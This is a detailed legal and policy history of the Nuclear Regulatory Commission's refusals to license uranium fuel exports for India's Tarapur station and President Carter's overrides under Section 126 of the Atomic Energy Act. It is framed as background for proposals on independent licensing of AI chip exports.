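# Presidential override of Nuclear Regulatory Commission export refusals: the Tarapur fuel case and its lessons for AI export licensing

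## Background: the Tarapur reactors and American control of their fuel

Exporting a nuclear reactor or its fuel from the United States requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, "the Commission"), a five-member agency that also licenses the country's civilian nuclear plants. Under Section 126 of the Atomic Energy Act, the President may authorize by executive order an export that the Commission has not licensed, and Congress then has a limited time to stop it. Jimmy Carter used this power in 1978 and again in 1980, both times to send uranium fuel to the Tarapur Atomic Power Station in India. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses American exports of advanced AI chips. Proposals to give that job to an independent body raise the question of what would happen if the body refused an export that the President wanted.

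### The station and the 1963 agreement

Tarapur lies on India's west coast, about 60 miles north of Bombay (now Mumbai). General Electric built two boiling-water reactors there, which use the heat of fission to boil ordinary water and the steam to drive a turbine. They entered service in 1969 as India's first commercial nuclear power plant, with a combined output of about 380 megawatts. Both still run, at a lower rating. World Nuclear News reported their return in 2026, after a shutdown that began in 2020, in *World's oldest operating nuclear units back on India's grid*.

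James Ramey, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American civil and military nuclear affairs, explained the project to Congress in 1963. His testimony is in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965). The region around Bombay was industrializing quickly, had few rivers suitable for hydroelectric power and lay far from the Indian coalfields, and India was already a net importer of oil. The American aid agency would lend up to $80 million. Ramey also presented the deal as the first under a new policy of assuring a long-term supply of fuel to foreign owners of enriched-uranium reactors, who could not plan a nuclear power programme with confidence without it.

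The two governments signed their agreement on 8 August 1963, and it took effect that October for a term of thirty years, until 1993. Under the agreement, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reprinted in full in *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), the United States would sell India "all requirements" of enriched uranium for Tarapur. India would use no other nuclear material in the station, except what the reactors produced from the American fuel. The agreement capped sales at 14,500 kilograms of the fissile isotope U-235, almost thirty years' supply at the rate of about 487 kilograms a year that India was requesting by 1979.

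In return, India agreed not to use anything it received for atomic weapons or any other military purpose, and to open the station, and any other plant that held the fuel, to inspection. It also agreed to reprocess used fuel in Indian plants only after the two governments had jointly determined that safeguards would work there. The United States had first option to buy any plutonium beyond the needs of India's civil programme.

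The parties read this bargain differently from the start. In Article VI India put on record, "in contrast to the position of the United States", that it accepted controls on the reactors only because the station would run entirely on American fuel. That reasoning leads easily to the position the Indian government had taken by 1980, that a halt in American supply would release India from its own obligations.

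American supply ended well before 1993. The NRC (1986) wrote to India's purchasing agent that the executive branch had recommended denying an application for fuel filed in 1981. The United Nations' treaty record, *Agreement for co-operation between the Government of the United States of America*, lists an amendment of 30 November 1982. That month, India and France announced that France would provide the fuel instead, according to ThePrint's *When President Jimmy Carter lobbied US Congress to allow sales of uranium*.

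### From reactor fuel to plutonium

Natural uranium is almost entirely U-238, with only about 0.7 per cent U-235, the isotope that splits readily enough to sustain a chain reaction in a reactor like Tarapur's. Enrichment raises that share. A power reactor needs a few per cent, whereas weapon designers usually want around 90. The fuel that India applied for in August 1979 contained at most 2.71 per cent, according to the NRC's analysis of the application, and could not be used in a bomb without a great deal of further enrichment. The consignment weighed 19,859 kilograms, roughly what the station used in a normal year, and was to go first to a plant at Hyderabad to be made into fuel assemblies.

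The worry was about the spent fuel. While fuel is in a reactor, some of its U-238 atoms absorb neutrons and turn into plutonium, which can also sustain an explosive chain reaction. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, they can be separated chemically. This is called reprocessing, and it is much easier than separating one isotope of uranium from another. Until the fuel is reprocessed, the plutonium stays inside intensely radioactive fuel rods.

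By 1980 India held about 200 tons of used American fuel from Tarapur. Victor Gilinsky, one of the five commissioners, estimated that it contained more than a ton of plutonium, or "100 bombs' worth", in testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980). India had long planned to build breeder reactors, which run on plutonium, but once separated from the used fuel, the same plutonium could also be used in bombs. The American position was awkward because each new shipment gave India a reason to keep observing the terms that covered the old fuel, but also added to the stock of plutonium that those terms were meant to control.

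### Safeguards on one station and on a whole country

Safeguards are a system of bookkeeping and inspection. The operator records and reports all nuclear material that enters, leaves or changes form, and inspectors visit to check the figures with their own measurements. Safeguards cannot physically prevent a government from taking the material, but they give other governments a good chance of finding out.

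At first, the United States held the right to inspect Tarapur. The IAEA took over that right in January 1971 under a three-way agreement with India and the United States. The agreement covered the two reactors, their first fuel (about 83 tonnes of uranium), all later shipments, and any plutonium produced from the fuel. If India moved Tarapur fuel to another plant, inspectors could follow it there for as long as it stayed. India could also withdraw material from the arrangement if it substituted an equal quantity of the same type. The agreement did not cover anything else that India built or bought for its nuclear programme.

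Full-scope safeguards cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities, including plants it designed and built without foreign help. Safeguards on a single station can give a supplier fair confidence that its uranium is not ending up in a weapon, but the supplier learns nothing from them about an uninspected reactor elsewhere in the country. Imported fuel may even indirectly help such a reactor by freeing domestic uranium for it.

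India accepted international inspection of some of its nuclear facilities but refused it for others. According to the State Department's fact sheet on Tarapur, which the U.S. Senate printed with its hearings, several facilities that India had built itself had no international inspection, and two years of American urging had not changed this. Henry Rowen, a professor of public management at Stanford University, told the senators that this was to be expected. In his view, Indian governments had asserted a right to make nuclear explosives since "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s for spreading civil nuclear technology, and American officials had kept hoping that they would change their position.

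### The test of May 1974

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from the CIRUS research reactor at Trombay, also near Bombay, rather than from Tarapur. Canada had supplied CIRUS in the 1950s. The reactor ran on natural uranium and used heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, to slow its neutrons. The United States had supplied the heavy water.

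India received the reactor and the heavy water without having to accept inspections. It had only promised to use them peacefully, and it maintained that it had kept its word because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Senator John Glenn of Ohio, who chaired the 1980 hearings, rejected this. He said Washington had told India in a diplomatic note four years before the test that no American material was to go into any nuclear explosive. American officials had been slow to admit that their own country had contributed to the test. Rowen recalled that the State Department had first backed India's statement that the device was wholly Indian, and had later retreated. Even in its 1980 fact sheet, the department said only that "most likely some" American heavy water had been used, while Glenn and Gilinsky treated its use as established.

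The test therefore broke no safeguards at Tarapur, and it is weak evidence that India would have diverted inspected fuel. It was strong evidence that a promise of peaceful use meant little if the parties had not agreed whether an explosion could be peaceful, and that a country could accept inspectors at one reactor while taking plutonium for a bomb from another. The United States dealt with the first problem at Tarapur by obtaining a clarification from India that it would use American fuel only at the station, and therefore not in any explosive, but the second problem required a broader rule.

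It also needed political will, which had been scarce. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them. According to the history *Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy*, the treaty was peripheral to the Nixon administration's foreign policy until India's nuclear test prompted a reassessment. India had never signed the treaty.

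### A separate licensing commission

In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that had made the Tarapur bargain. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 the commission developed and produced nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. According to the NRC's own history, a growing number of critics in the 1960s charged that the regulation was too lax on radiation standards, reactor safety and the siting of plants. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. Congress declared in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* that separating licensing from the commission's other work was in the public interest. President Gerald Ford signed the Act on 11 October 1974, and both successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC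 took over regulation. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over most of the rest, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

The complaints that led to the old agency's abolition were mainly about domestic reactors, but the NRC was given export licensing along with everything else that required a licence. The NRC later said this was because its staff oversaw safeguards at American plants, and so could judge how well safeguards worked abroad, and because it was an independent agency. It added that it had generally been more alert than the executive branch to the need for full and effective safeguards.

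The new Commission was "independent" in two senses at the time. It did not promote reactors or build weapons, so it had no stake of that kind in approving a sale. Its members also decided by majority vote of those present, and the law limited the President's power to dismiss them, whereas a bureau inside a department would have answered to a cabinet secretary.

Until January 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both sold the fuel and licensed nuclear exports, so it could carry out its own promise to supply India. After that, the promise still bound the United States government, but the export licence depended on the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who had not made the promise. The 1963 agreement did not provide for this division. Its article on reactor equipment made exports subject to American licence requirements, but its article on fuel did not mention them.

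Disputes began within a year. In late 1975 the Edlow International Company, India's agent, applied for licences to export fuel for Tarapur containing about 550 kilograms of U-235. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the applications before the Commission. *Environmentalists Attack NRC's Nuclear Fuel Export Licensing*, an article published at the time in Environmental Law Reporter, remarked that they had gone "where few have dared to tread". The Commission issued formal decisions on Tarapur in 1976 and 1977.

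### The Non-Proliferation Act and three votes on fuel

Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (NNPA) on 10 March 1978. Glenn, its main Senate sponsor, called the Indian test a prime motivation for it. The Act made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to countries not recognized as nuclear-weapon states, after a grace period that ended on 10 March 1980. Congress intended the two years for negotiation. A House committee had named India and South Africa as the countries the condition would affect most.

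The same Act tightened the rule on exports and gave the President the power to override the Commission. Carter wrote in an April 1978 message, published by the American Presidency Project as *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, that before the Act there had been "no clear way" to proceed when the Commission could not decide on a licence. India's fuel supply soon tested both the tighter rule and the override.

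The Commission voted on fuel for Tarapur three times under the NNPA, and John Ahearne, its chairman in 1980, described the votes to the U.S. Senate. Two of them led to presidential overrides. Only four commissioners took part in the vote before the 1978 override, and they split. The 1980 refusal was unanimous, with a formal count of 4–0 because Commissioner Richard Kennedy was absent. The Commission's order records that he would have voted for it too, so Ahearne described the vote as 5–0. The quantities below come from Carter's message (1978), the NRC (1979) and ThePrint (1980).

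| Decision | The Commission's result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 1978 | Split 2–2, so no licence | Carter authorized the export of 7,638 kg of low-enriched uranium by executive order on 27 April |
| 23 March 1979 | 3–2 in favour | The Commission issued a licence for 16,804 kg the same day |
| 16 May 1980 | Unanimous refusal | Carter authorized 39,718 kg by executive order in June; the House voted to disapprove, but the Senate motion failed by 46 votes to 48 |

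## The steps of Section 126, from application to presidential order

Carter cited Section 126 in both of his Tarapur orders. It sets out who must act on a nuclear export application, in what order and, for most steps, by when. Congress has amended the section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Export licensing procedures*, only lightly since March 1978 and has kept the original deadlines. An ordinary licence requires two approvals. The executive branch must judge that the export will not harm American security, and the Commission must find that it meets the legal criteria. A presidential order can replace the Commission's approval, but the Commission cannot proceed without the executive branch's.

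### The executive branch judgment

An exporter files an application with the NRC's Office of International Programs under *Application for a specific license*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. If that type of export needs individual review by the executive branch, the NRC promptly forwards the application, and both review it at the same time. The Commission can send questions at the start, which the executive branch must address in its written replies.

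The Secretary of State then notifies the Commission of the executive branch's judgment that the export will not be "inimical to the common defense and security", or that no export in its category would be, because such exports have no significance for nuclear explosives.

State leads the review and consults other departments. The Act required the Secretary of State to draw up procedures acceptable to the Secretaries of Energy, Defense and Commerce, and to the NRC. Each department consulted has a deadline for its views and a named official responsible for meeting it. The procedures must also set out how to settle disagreements within and between departments, and how to appeal them to higher officials. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also had a say in the procedures until Congress abolished that agency and removed the reference to its director in 1998.

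The executive branch has sixty days from receiving the application. The Secretary of State may allow more time in the national interest, and must then tell the foreign affairs committees of both houses. The statute sets no limit on the extra time.

The judgment has to cover two matters: how far the export meets the criteria in force, and how far the buyer has kept to its existing agreement with the United States. The Secretary may also address other factors, and the statute lists three:

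- whether the licence would materially advance American non-proliferation policy, by encouraging the buyer to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or take part in certain other undertakings
- whether a refusal would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation objectives
- whether the buyer has agreed that another supplier country will apply essentially the same conditions to the American export, and whether that country would do so acceptably.

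The factor about the harm of a refusal is worded almost identically to the test the President later applies in an override. The State Department can therefore make the case for an override before the Commission votes. The Commission, however, has to decide whether the export meets the criteria, which do not include the diplomatic harm of a refusal.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance or denial of licenses* requires the Commission to deny any export that the executive branch does not recommend. For example, the executive branch recommended denying the Tarapur application of 1981, so the Commission's own opinion of the export would have made no difference.

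### The Commission's findings and the referral

After a favourable judgment, the Commission must make its own findings. It decides whether the export meets the statutory criteria or their equivalent, based on "a reasonable judgment" of the foreign government's assurances and other information the federal government holds. If the export meets them, the Commission must grant the licence. It has no general discretion to refuse a lawful export as unwise, although one of its own criteria, harm to the common defense and security, is broad. To refuse a licence, the Commission states that it cannot make the findings.

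Congress allowed some shortcuts. The Commission may make one finding for several similar applications from the same country, or find that nothing material has changed since it last approved a similar export to that country. It may send people abroad to check the safeguards but does not have to.

The procedure is more open than most export licensing. The U.S. Code's *Regulations establishing Commission procedures* requires written opinions with any dissents, public notice of decisions and a record of votes. It also provides for public participation, including hearings, when the Commission concludes that this would serve the public interest and help it reach its findings. No one has a right to a formal hearing on the record. All this was fairly new in 1978. The NRC noted in its new export rules that neither it nor the Atomic Energy Commission had received a petition to intervene in an export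 case before 2 March 1976. Today the NRC's *Written comments* rule lets anyone comment in writing within 30 days of the public notice of an application.

If the Commission cannot make the findings, it must publish a decision with its reasons and any separate views, and submit the application to the President. This referral is automatic, so the exporter does not have to appeal and the Commission cannot hold on to the application.

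### The executive order and the wait before Congress

The President reviews the Commission's decision and may then authorize the export by executive order, but must first determine that withholding it "would be seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation objectives or would otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security. The statute sets no deadline for this step. Carter signed the 1978 order a week after the Commission's split vote, and the 1980 order 34 days after its refusal.

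Much of the President's advice on whether to override the Commission comes from the department that has already approved the export. Under Carter's *Functions Relating to Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (1978), as the notes in the U.S. Code summarize it, the Secretary of State prepares the information and recommendations for the President's functions under Section 126. The Secretary also gives the earlier judgment in favor of the export, which the Commission could not act on.

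The President sends the order to Congress with an explanation of why the export should go ahead in light of the Commission's decision, and the goods cannot leave until Congress has been in continuous session for sixty days. The House and Senate foreign affairs committees have 45 of those days to report, under the U.S. Code's *Congressional review procedures*. If both houses adopt a concurrent resolution of disapproval in the sixty-day period, the statute forbids the export, although a 1983 Supreme Court decision put the validity of such resolutions in doubt.

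Under the U.S. Code, the count of days of continuous session leaves out any day on which either house is away for a break of more than three days with a fixed return date, so a summer recess can add weeks to the wait. Only a final adjournment breaks the continuity of the session.

Carter's orders were short. The 1978 order authorized one numbered application and the 1980 order authorized seven. Apart from the sixty-day wait, neither set a delivery schedule or conditions on the shipments. Under an override, the executive order replaces the NRC licence that would otherwise supply these details.

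Carter dealt with this gap in a memorandum of 3 October 1980, three and a half months after the second order. It authorized an official to determine the "time, terms and conditions" of exports under any override order, past or future, and to issue rules for doing so. The U.S. Code prints the memorandum without the name of the official. The President kept the decision to override, but the administration could now adjust the pace and conditions of deliveries without a new executive order. The memorandum did not mention the Commission or any further submission to Congress.

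### When the Commission does not decide

Section 126 has a separate route for delay, because a commission that could not lawfully approve an export might avoid a referral by putting off its decision. If the Commission has not finished within sixty days of receiving a favourable executive branch judgment, it must explain why to the applicant in writing. If it has still not finished after another sixty days, the President may authorize the export by executive order. The President must make the same determination as after a referral and also find that further delay would be excessive. The order then goes to Congress for sixty days, as it does after a referral.

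Two events can postpone this power. If the Commission has begun procedures for public participation, the President must wait until sixty days after they end. If the Commission has sent the executive branch additional concerns or requests for information within sixty days of receiving the judgment, the President must wait until sixty days after a full response.

The executive branch can end the pause for questions by answering them, although the statute does not specify who decides whether an answer is full. The Commission controls the pause for public proceedings, and Section 126 sets no maximum length for them, so the Commission could delay a decision longer by holding a public hearing than by not acting on the application.

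This route gives an exporter no remedy if the executive branch is slow. The time limit runs from the date the Commission receives the judgment, so the Secretary of State can delay an application indefinitely by repeatedly extending the review, and need only notify the two committees.

Neither Tarapur order used the delay route. Both authorized exports that the Commission had referred to Carter, and neither contains a finding of excessive delay.

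### An invented application, day by day

Suppose an American company applies to ship the first fuel for a new reactor in a country that has never bought American nuclear fuel. The NRC receives the application and forwards it to the executive branch on day 0. The State Department sends a favourable judgment on day 60, its deadline.

In the referral case, the Commission takes forty days and announces on day 100 that it cannot make the findings. The President receives the application the same day, signs an order on day 110 and sends it to Congress. The committees have until day 155 to report, and the sixty-day period ends on day 170.

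In the delay case, the Commission has not decided by day 120 and explains the delay to the company. The further sixty days end on day 180. The President signs an order immediately afterward, and the congressional review period ends on day 240.

Suppose the Commission sends the executive branch a list of questions on day 90, while it can still postpone an order this way. The executive branch answers in full on day 150, so the President has to wait until day 210. An answer before day 120 would not have extended the wait, because the sixty days after it would have ended before day 180. If the Commission instead opens public proceedings on day 100 and closes them on day 220, the President has to wait until day 280.

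| Event | Referral | Delay, no pause | Delay, with questions | Delay, with public proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC receives and forwards the application | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State sends a favourable judgment | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Commission publishes its decision and refers the case | 100 | – | – | – |
| Commission explains the delay to the applicant | – | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| President signs the order and sends it to Congress | 110 | 180 | 210 | 280 |
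| Sixty days before Congress end | 170 | 240 | 270 | 340 |

These figures assume that Congress takes no long break. A thirty-day recess during the last period would add thirty days to the bottom row.

An early, reasoned refusal sends the case to the President sooner than inaction would. A commission that mainly wants to delay a shipment therefore has an incentive to keep the case open, even though refusing would put its objections before Congress and the public.

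### Which decisions reach the commissioners

Section 126 assigns the findings to "the Commission", but the five members do not vote on every export. The NRC's detailed rules are in Part 110 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The NRC's *Commission review* rule reserves these applications for the commissioners themselves:

- reactors and other nuclear facilities
- more than five effective kilograms of high-enriched uranium, plutonium or uranium-233 (an effective kilogram is a unit that takes account of how enriched the uranium is)
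- assistance with enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production, advanced reactors or plutonium fuel, with some exceptions
- the first export of uranium or other nuclear material to a country for nuclear use since 10 March 1978
- first exports above set amounts to countries on two restricted lists
- some exports of highly radioactive sources.

The Commission also reviews any application that raises "significant policy issues". The staff can handle the rest, along with the routine work of receiving applications, forwarding them and corresponding with the State Department.

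The list of exports that the executive branch must review individually differs from the commissioners' list and is broader in places. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, it includes the first nuclear material or equipment for any foreign reactor, every export to a country on the restricted lists, and any export of more than one effective kilogram of high-enriched uranium. The commissioners' threshold for high-enriched uranium is five effective kilograms.

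The application in the invented example would go to both the executive branch and the commissioners, because the fuel is the first for the reactor and for the country. Under the present rules, a repeat order of low-enriched fuel, such as India's in 1979, would probably reach the commissioners only if it raised policy issues. The Tarapur application would almost certainly have reached them on those grounds, but in general someone at the NRC or in the executive branch has to recognize that an application is sensitive.

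The referral rule in Part 110 closely follows the statute. It excludes radioactive waste and byproduct material (mostly radioactive material for medical and industrial use). If the Commission cannot make the necessary finding for an export of byproduct material, it denies the licence without referring the application to the President.

These rules were under revision in 2026. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale within eighteen months. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists a rule called "Revisions to Export Requirement", which amends Part 110. The NRC planned to issue it as a final rule, without a public comment period. The planned date slipped repeatedly. It was 30 January 2026 in a schedule compiled by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group. By March the NRC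 was planning for 18 June, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, listed 27 August. The schedules give little more than a title and a date, so they do not show whether the rule moves any decision from the commissioners to staff.

The NRC's *Sunset Rule*, which took effect in January 2026, also amended Part 110. It attached expiry dates to some NRC regulations, which will lapse on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends them, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. In the July 2026 text of Part 110, the sections on review, criteria and referral had no expiry date. The NRC had last amended the lists of exports for review in October 2021 and the referral rule in 2010. A new rule could change how the agency divides its work, but only Congress can change the deadlines, referral or override in Section 126.

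### Yearly extensions for Euratom

Section 126 also contains a presidential power, easily confused with the override, that concerned the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), through which the United States supplied nuclear fuel to western Europe. The NNPA required exports to be subject to a US right of consent to reprocessing. Carter (1980) told Congress in *Exports of Nuclear Fuels* that the agreements with Euratom contained no such right. Strict application of the new law would have cut off some of the closest US allies.

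Section 126a(2) suspended the conditions on reprocessing and on transfer to third countries for up to two years for a group of nations that agreed to negotiate. The President could then extend the suspension by executive order, a year at a time, if he determined that ending cooperation would seriously prejudice non-proliferation objectives or otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security. Euratom agreed to talks in July 1978. Carter signed the first extension in February 1980, and he and his three successors issued sixteen in all. Bill Clinton signed the last in March 1995, and it ran to the end of that year.

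An extension removed two obstacles for a whole group of buyers but did not authorize any shipments, and the NRC still decided each application individually. In 1980, for example, the State Department informed the NRC by letter that, given Carter's order, one pending Euratom application now met the Act's requirements. The President had to notify Congress of each extension but did not have to wait sixty days, and Congress could intervene only by joint resolution. India could not have benefited because the provision applied only to groups of nations.

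### A waiver of full-scope safeguards

Section 128, titled *Additional export criterion and procedures* in the U.S. Code, made full-scope safeguards a condition for any export application filed after 10 September 1979, and for earlier ones if the first shipment would leave on or after 10 March 1980. The President can waive the condition for a single country by notifying the Commission of a determination worded much like the one for an override.

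The waiver comes before the Commission's decision and removes only one criterion. The Commission must still find that all the others are met, and it issues the licence itself. The first such licence for a country then goes to Congress for sixty days of continuous session, together with the President's reasons, the executive branch judgment and any opinion from the Commission.

The vote in Congress has larger consequences than a vote on an override, where disapproval stops only the exports in the order. If Congress disapproves here, the country can receive no further exports of nuclear material, facilities or sensitive technology for the rest of that Congress unless it accepts full-scope safeguards. The President can also ask Congress to reconsider because the country has made significant progress or because foreign policy interests require it. If Congress does not disapprove, the condition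 stops applying to the country, but one licence must go back to Congress for review every twelve months.

| | Override, Section 126b(2) | Extension, Section 126a(2) | Waiver, Section 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | The applications named in the order | A group of nations, for a year at a time | One country without full-scope safeguards |
| Timing | After a referral or long delay | Before the Commission decides | Before the Commission decides |
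| What the President sets aside | The need for a Commission licence | Conditions on reprocessing and transfer | The full-scope safeguards condition |
| Who authorizes the shipment | The President | The Commission | The Commission |
| Review by Congress | Sixty days; concurrent resolution | Notice; joint resolution | Sixty days, repeated yearly; concurrent resolution |

Carter's 1980 order for Tarapur cited the override power and did not mention Section 128, even though India had refused full-scope safeguards and the grace period had ended three months earlier. One of the main disagreements between the Commission and the administration was whether Section 128's condition applied to the Tarapur applications.

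## What the Commission had to find, and why it refused the fuel in 1980

The Commission gave Carter two legal reasons for refusing the Tarapur applications in May 1980. The grace period for full-scope safeguards had ended, and India's promises about the fuel might not last. Both reasons concerned the findings required by statute, a much narrower question than whether the sale was a good idea.

### What a statutory finding is

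A statutory finding is the Commission's own determination that an export meets the legal criteria for a licence. Most of the criteria for reactor fuel are the six in Section 127 of the Atomic Energy Act. The buyer must keep the new material and earlier American exports under IAEA safeguards and guard them adequately. It must not use them in a nuclear explosive or in research on one, and it needs American consent to reprocess them or pass them to another country. Section 109 sets a shorter list for reactor parts, covering safeguards, peaceful use and transfer to other countries. Section 128 also requires full-scope safeguards for fuel, but not for parts.

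Most of these criteria require the Commission to predict whether the buyer's assurances will still hold years later, so it can fail to make a finding even if the buyer has broken no promise. That was the difficulty with Tarapur. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Discussion of Tarapur Export License* (1980), the transcript of a closed meeting three days before the vote, James Shea, the head of its export office, told the commissioners that India was then meeting the conditions for parts; the staff's doubts were about the future.

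The history of Tarapur includes three outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- In a refusal on the law, a majority of the members present conclude that they cannot make one or more of the findings.
- In a tied vote, there is no majority either way. The Commission cannot issue the licence, but as a body it has not concluded that the export fails any criterion.
- A recommendation against an export is advice that sending it would be a mistake.

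Under Section 126, recommendations come from the executive branch, and the commissioners took care not to make one. In their decision of 16 May, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980), they wrote that their inability to issue the licences "should not be read as a recommendation one way or the other".

### The tie of April 1978

The Commission first applied the new criteria to Tarapur about six weeks after Carter signed the NNPA. Its four members were chairman Joseph Hendrie, Victor Gilinsky, Richard Kennedy and Peter Bradford. All four are on the attendance list of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Reactor Licensing Schedules* (1978), held the day before the vote. Gilinsky and Bradford wrote an opinion against approval, so the two votes in favour must have come from Hendrie and Kennedy.

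Gilinsky and Bradford objected to India's view that a halt in American supply would release it from its obligations under the 1963 agreement. The NNPA had made a halt likely within two years, because India firmly opposed full-scope safeguards. The two commissioners therefore could not find that the safeguards, the ban on explosive use and the American veto on reprocessing would last. They would have accepted an assurance that these protections would survive whatever happened to the agreement, but India did not give one.

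The Commission referred the application to Carter on 24 April. Carter's first override broke a deadlock, since no majority of the Commission had found India's assurances inadequate.

### The licence of March 1979

By the time it decided on the next application, the Commission had a fifth member, John Ahearne, and legal advice on how to treat the grace period. The general counsel's office had given that advice on 13 February 1979, and *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act*, by general counsel Leonard Bickwit (1980), later summarized it. The advice was that Congress meant exports to continue during the grace period, with two exceptions. The Commission could decline if the buyer was breaking its obligations or might do so before the period ended. It could also decline if events since the Act had made the buyer significantly less likely to comply, during the period or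 afterwards.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Discussion of Tarapur* (1979) records a closed session two days later, which all five members attended. On 23 March they voted 3–2 to issue the licence. Hendrie and Kennedy reasoned that Congress had expected exports to India to continue during the grace period. Ahearne, who explained the decision in some thirty pages, relied more on India's recent conduct. Ahearne thought Prime Minister Morarji Desai's government had taken "truly significant steps" towards American non-proliferation goals and turned away from nuclear weapons.

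Gilinsky and Bradford dissented on the same grounds as before, in an opinion that the NRC later filed with Bickwit's memorandum. The problem was now more pressing because all shipments might have to stop in less than a year. They did not believe that Congress wanted the Commission to "turn a blind eye" to the possibility that India would then put all its American fuel beyond American control. They also thought that India was wrong about its rights. In the 1966 fuel contract, India had agreed to comply with American laws on the supply of nuclear material, including later changes to those laws, and a 1971 amendment required the buyer to obtain all necessary licences. On that reading, a cutoff under the NNPA would not breach the American promise. But India showed no sign of accepting this argument, and winning it would not have brought the fuel back.

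If, as the dissenters argued, the prospect of a cutoff was enough to defeat the findings, the Commission could not have licensed fuel for India at any point in the grace period unless India changed its position, even though Congress had created the period largely with India in mind. Gilinsky and Bradford replied that the Commission could not forbid an export, only refer it to the President, who had broader discretion and could still allow fuel to reach India during the grace period. They added that the Commission had considered more than a hundred major export applications and had referred only the 1978 Tarapur case.

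### The seven applications of 1980

The 1980 decision covered two loads of fuel and five applications for replacement parts. Each load contained 19,858.8 kilograms of uranium, and the two together made up the 39,718 kilograms in Carter's order.

Sources differ on when India's agent, Edlow, applied for the first load. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's original order of 16 May 1980 gives the date as 1 November 1977. The Commission's revised version of 9 June, which the U.S. Senate printed, gives 20 September 1978, as does the State Department's legal memorandum. The later date is almost certainly right, because the Commission made the correction deliberately and the new date matches Glenn's statement at the hearings that both applications followed the passage of the NNPA. Both dates fall before the September 1979 filing deadline, so the error did not affect the legal dispute. Edlow applied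 for the second load on 17 August 1979, 24 days before that deadline.

Most of the delay that followed was at the State Department. It recommended the first load on 28 March 1979, five days after the Commission had licensed the previous one, and in July it answered a round of questions. On 15 August the Commission noted a change of leadership in India, asked how this affected the department's analysis, and put off its decision until it had a reply. It sent a reminder in October. The department replied on 7 May 1980, almost nine months after the question and two months after the grace period had ended. It recommended the second load that day.

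The Commission then met in closed session for 25 minutes on 13 May. The public vote on 16 May took two minutes, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Affirmation Session 80-23* (1980). Ahearne told the senators there had been little debate because this time the law was clear.

### The dispute over the grace period

The dispute was over the wording of the two time limits in Section 128. The full-scope safeguards condition applies to an application that "is filed" after 10 September 1979, and to an earlier one if the first export "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980. Edlow had filed both applications in time and had planned to ship both loads of fuel before March 1980, but neither had left by the day of the vote.

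The State Department took "would occur" to refer to the shipping date the applicant had reasonably planned when it applied, which made both loads exempt. The Commission held that the condition applied to any fuel that had not left by 10 March 1980, whatever the reason.

The department had put its position to the Commission in a single sentence on 7 May. James Michel, its deputy legal adviser, set out the full argument in a memorandum that the U.S. Senate printed with its hearings. It was dated 18 June, a month after the vote. Michel first argued that the provision used different verb forms for filing and for shipments, and that courts usually treat such a change as a change of meaning. If Congress had wanted a fixed deadline for shipments, he argued, it could have written one as plainly as it wrote the deadline for filing.

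Michel then turned to the report on the bill, in which the Senate committee said the second time limit was intended to stop exporters from filing a mass of applications for future years just before the first limit. The committee also told the NRC not to permit other "highly unusual proposals" meant to get round the law. Michel concluded that the Commission should ask whether an application was an attempt to evade the law. The Tarapur applications were not, since each covered one year's supply and had a shipping date in line with past practice.

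The Commission relied on the purpose of the Act. Bickwit told the commissioners that the department's position was "not defensible". He quoted the House committee, which had called full-scope safeguards "indispensable" to any comprehensive policy against the spread of nuclear weapons and said that American cooperation with India and South Africa could continue only if they put their uninspected plants under safeguards. He also quoted Joseph Nye, a State Department official who had complained at a House hearing in May 1977 about an "18-month guillotine" in the bill, after which "a uranium embargo would begin" for countries that had not reached agreement. The Commission repeated Nye's word in its order, writing that Congress had contemplated a "guillotine" effect.

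Michel had a good reply to this. The Commission had treated Nye's complaint about an early version of the bill as the intention of Congress, but Congress changed the bill after he objected. It made the condition easier for the President to waive, required both houses rather than one to overturn a waiver, and replaced a single cutoff at eighteen months with the two time limits. In Michel's account, these were concessions, in return for which the administration accepted the principle of full-scope safeguards.

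Nye's later testimony was harder for the department to explain. In May 1978, two months after the Act became law, he told a Senate subcommittee that a country must put all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards "within 2 years" to receive American supplies after that time. He added that India knew when the requirement would take effect. Bickwit had quoted similar words in his first memorandum, and his rejoinder of 25 June pointed out that Michel had not addressed them. The testimony carries weight because Nye was describing the enacted law, at a hearing about Tarapur, on behalf of the department that now denied there was a fixed date. But he was also defending Carter's first override, which gave him a reason to stress that a cutoff was coming, and he did not discuss an application that Washington itself had delayed.

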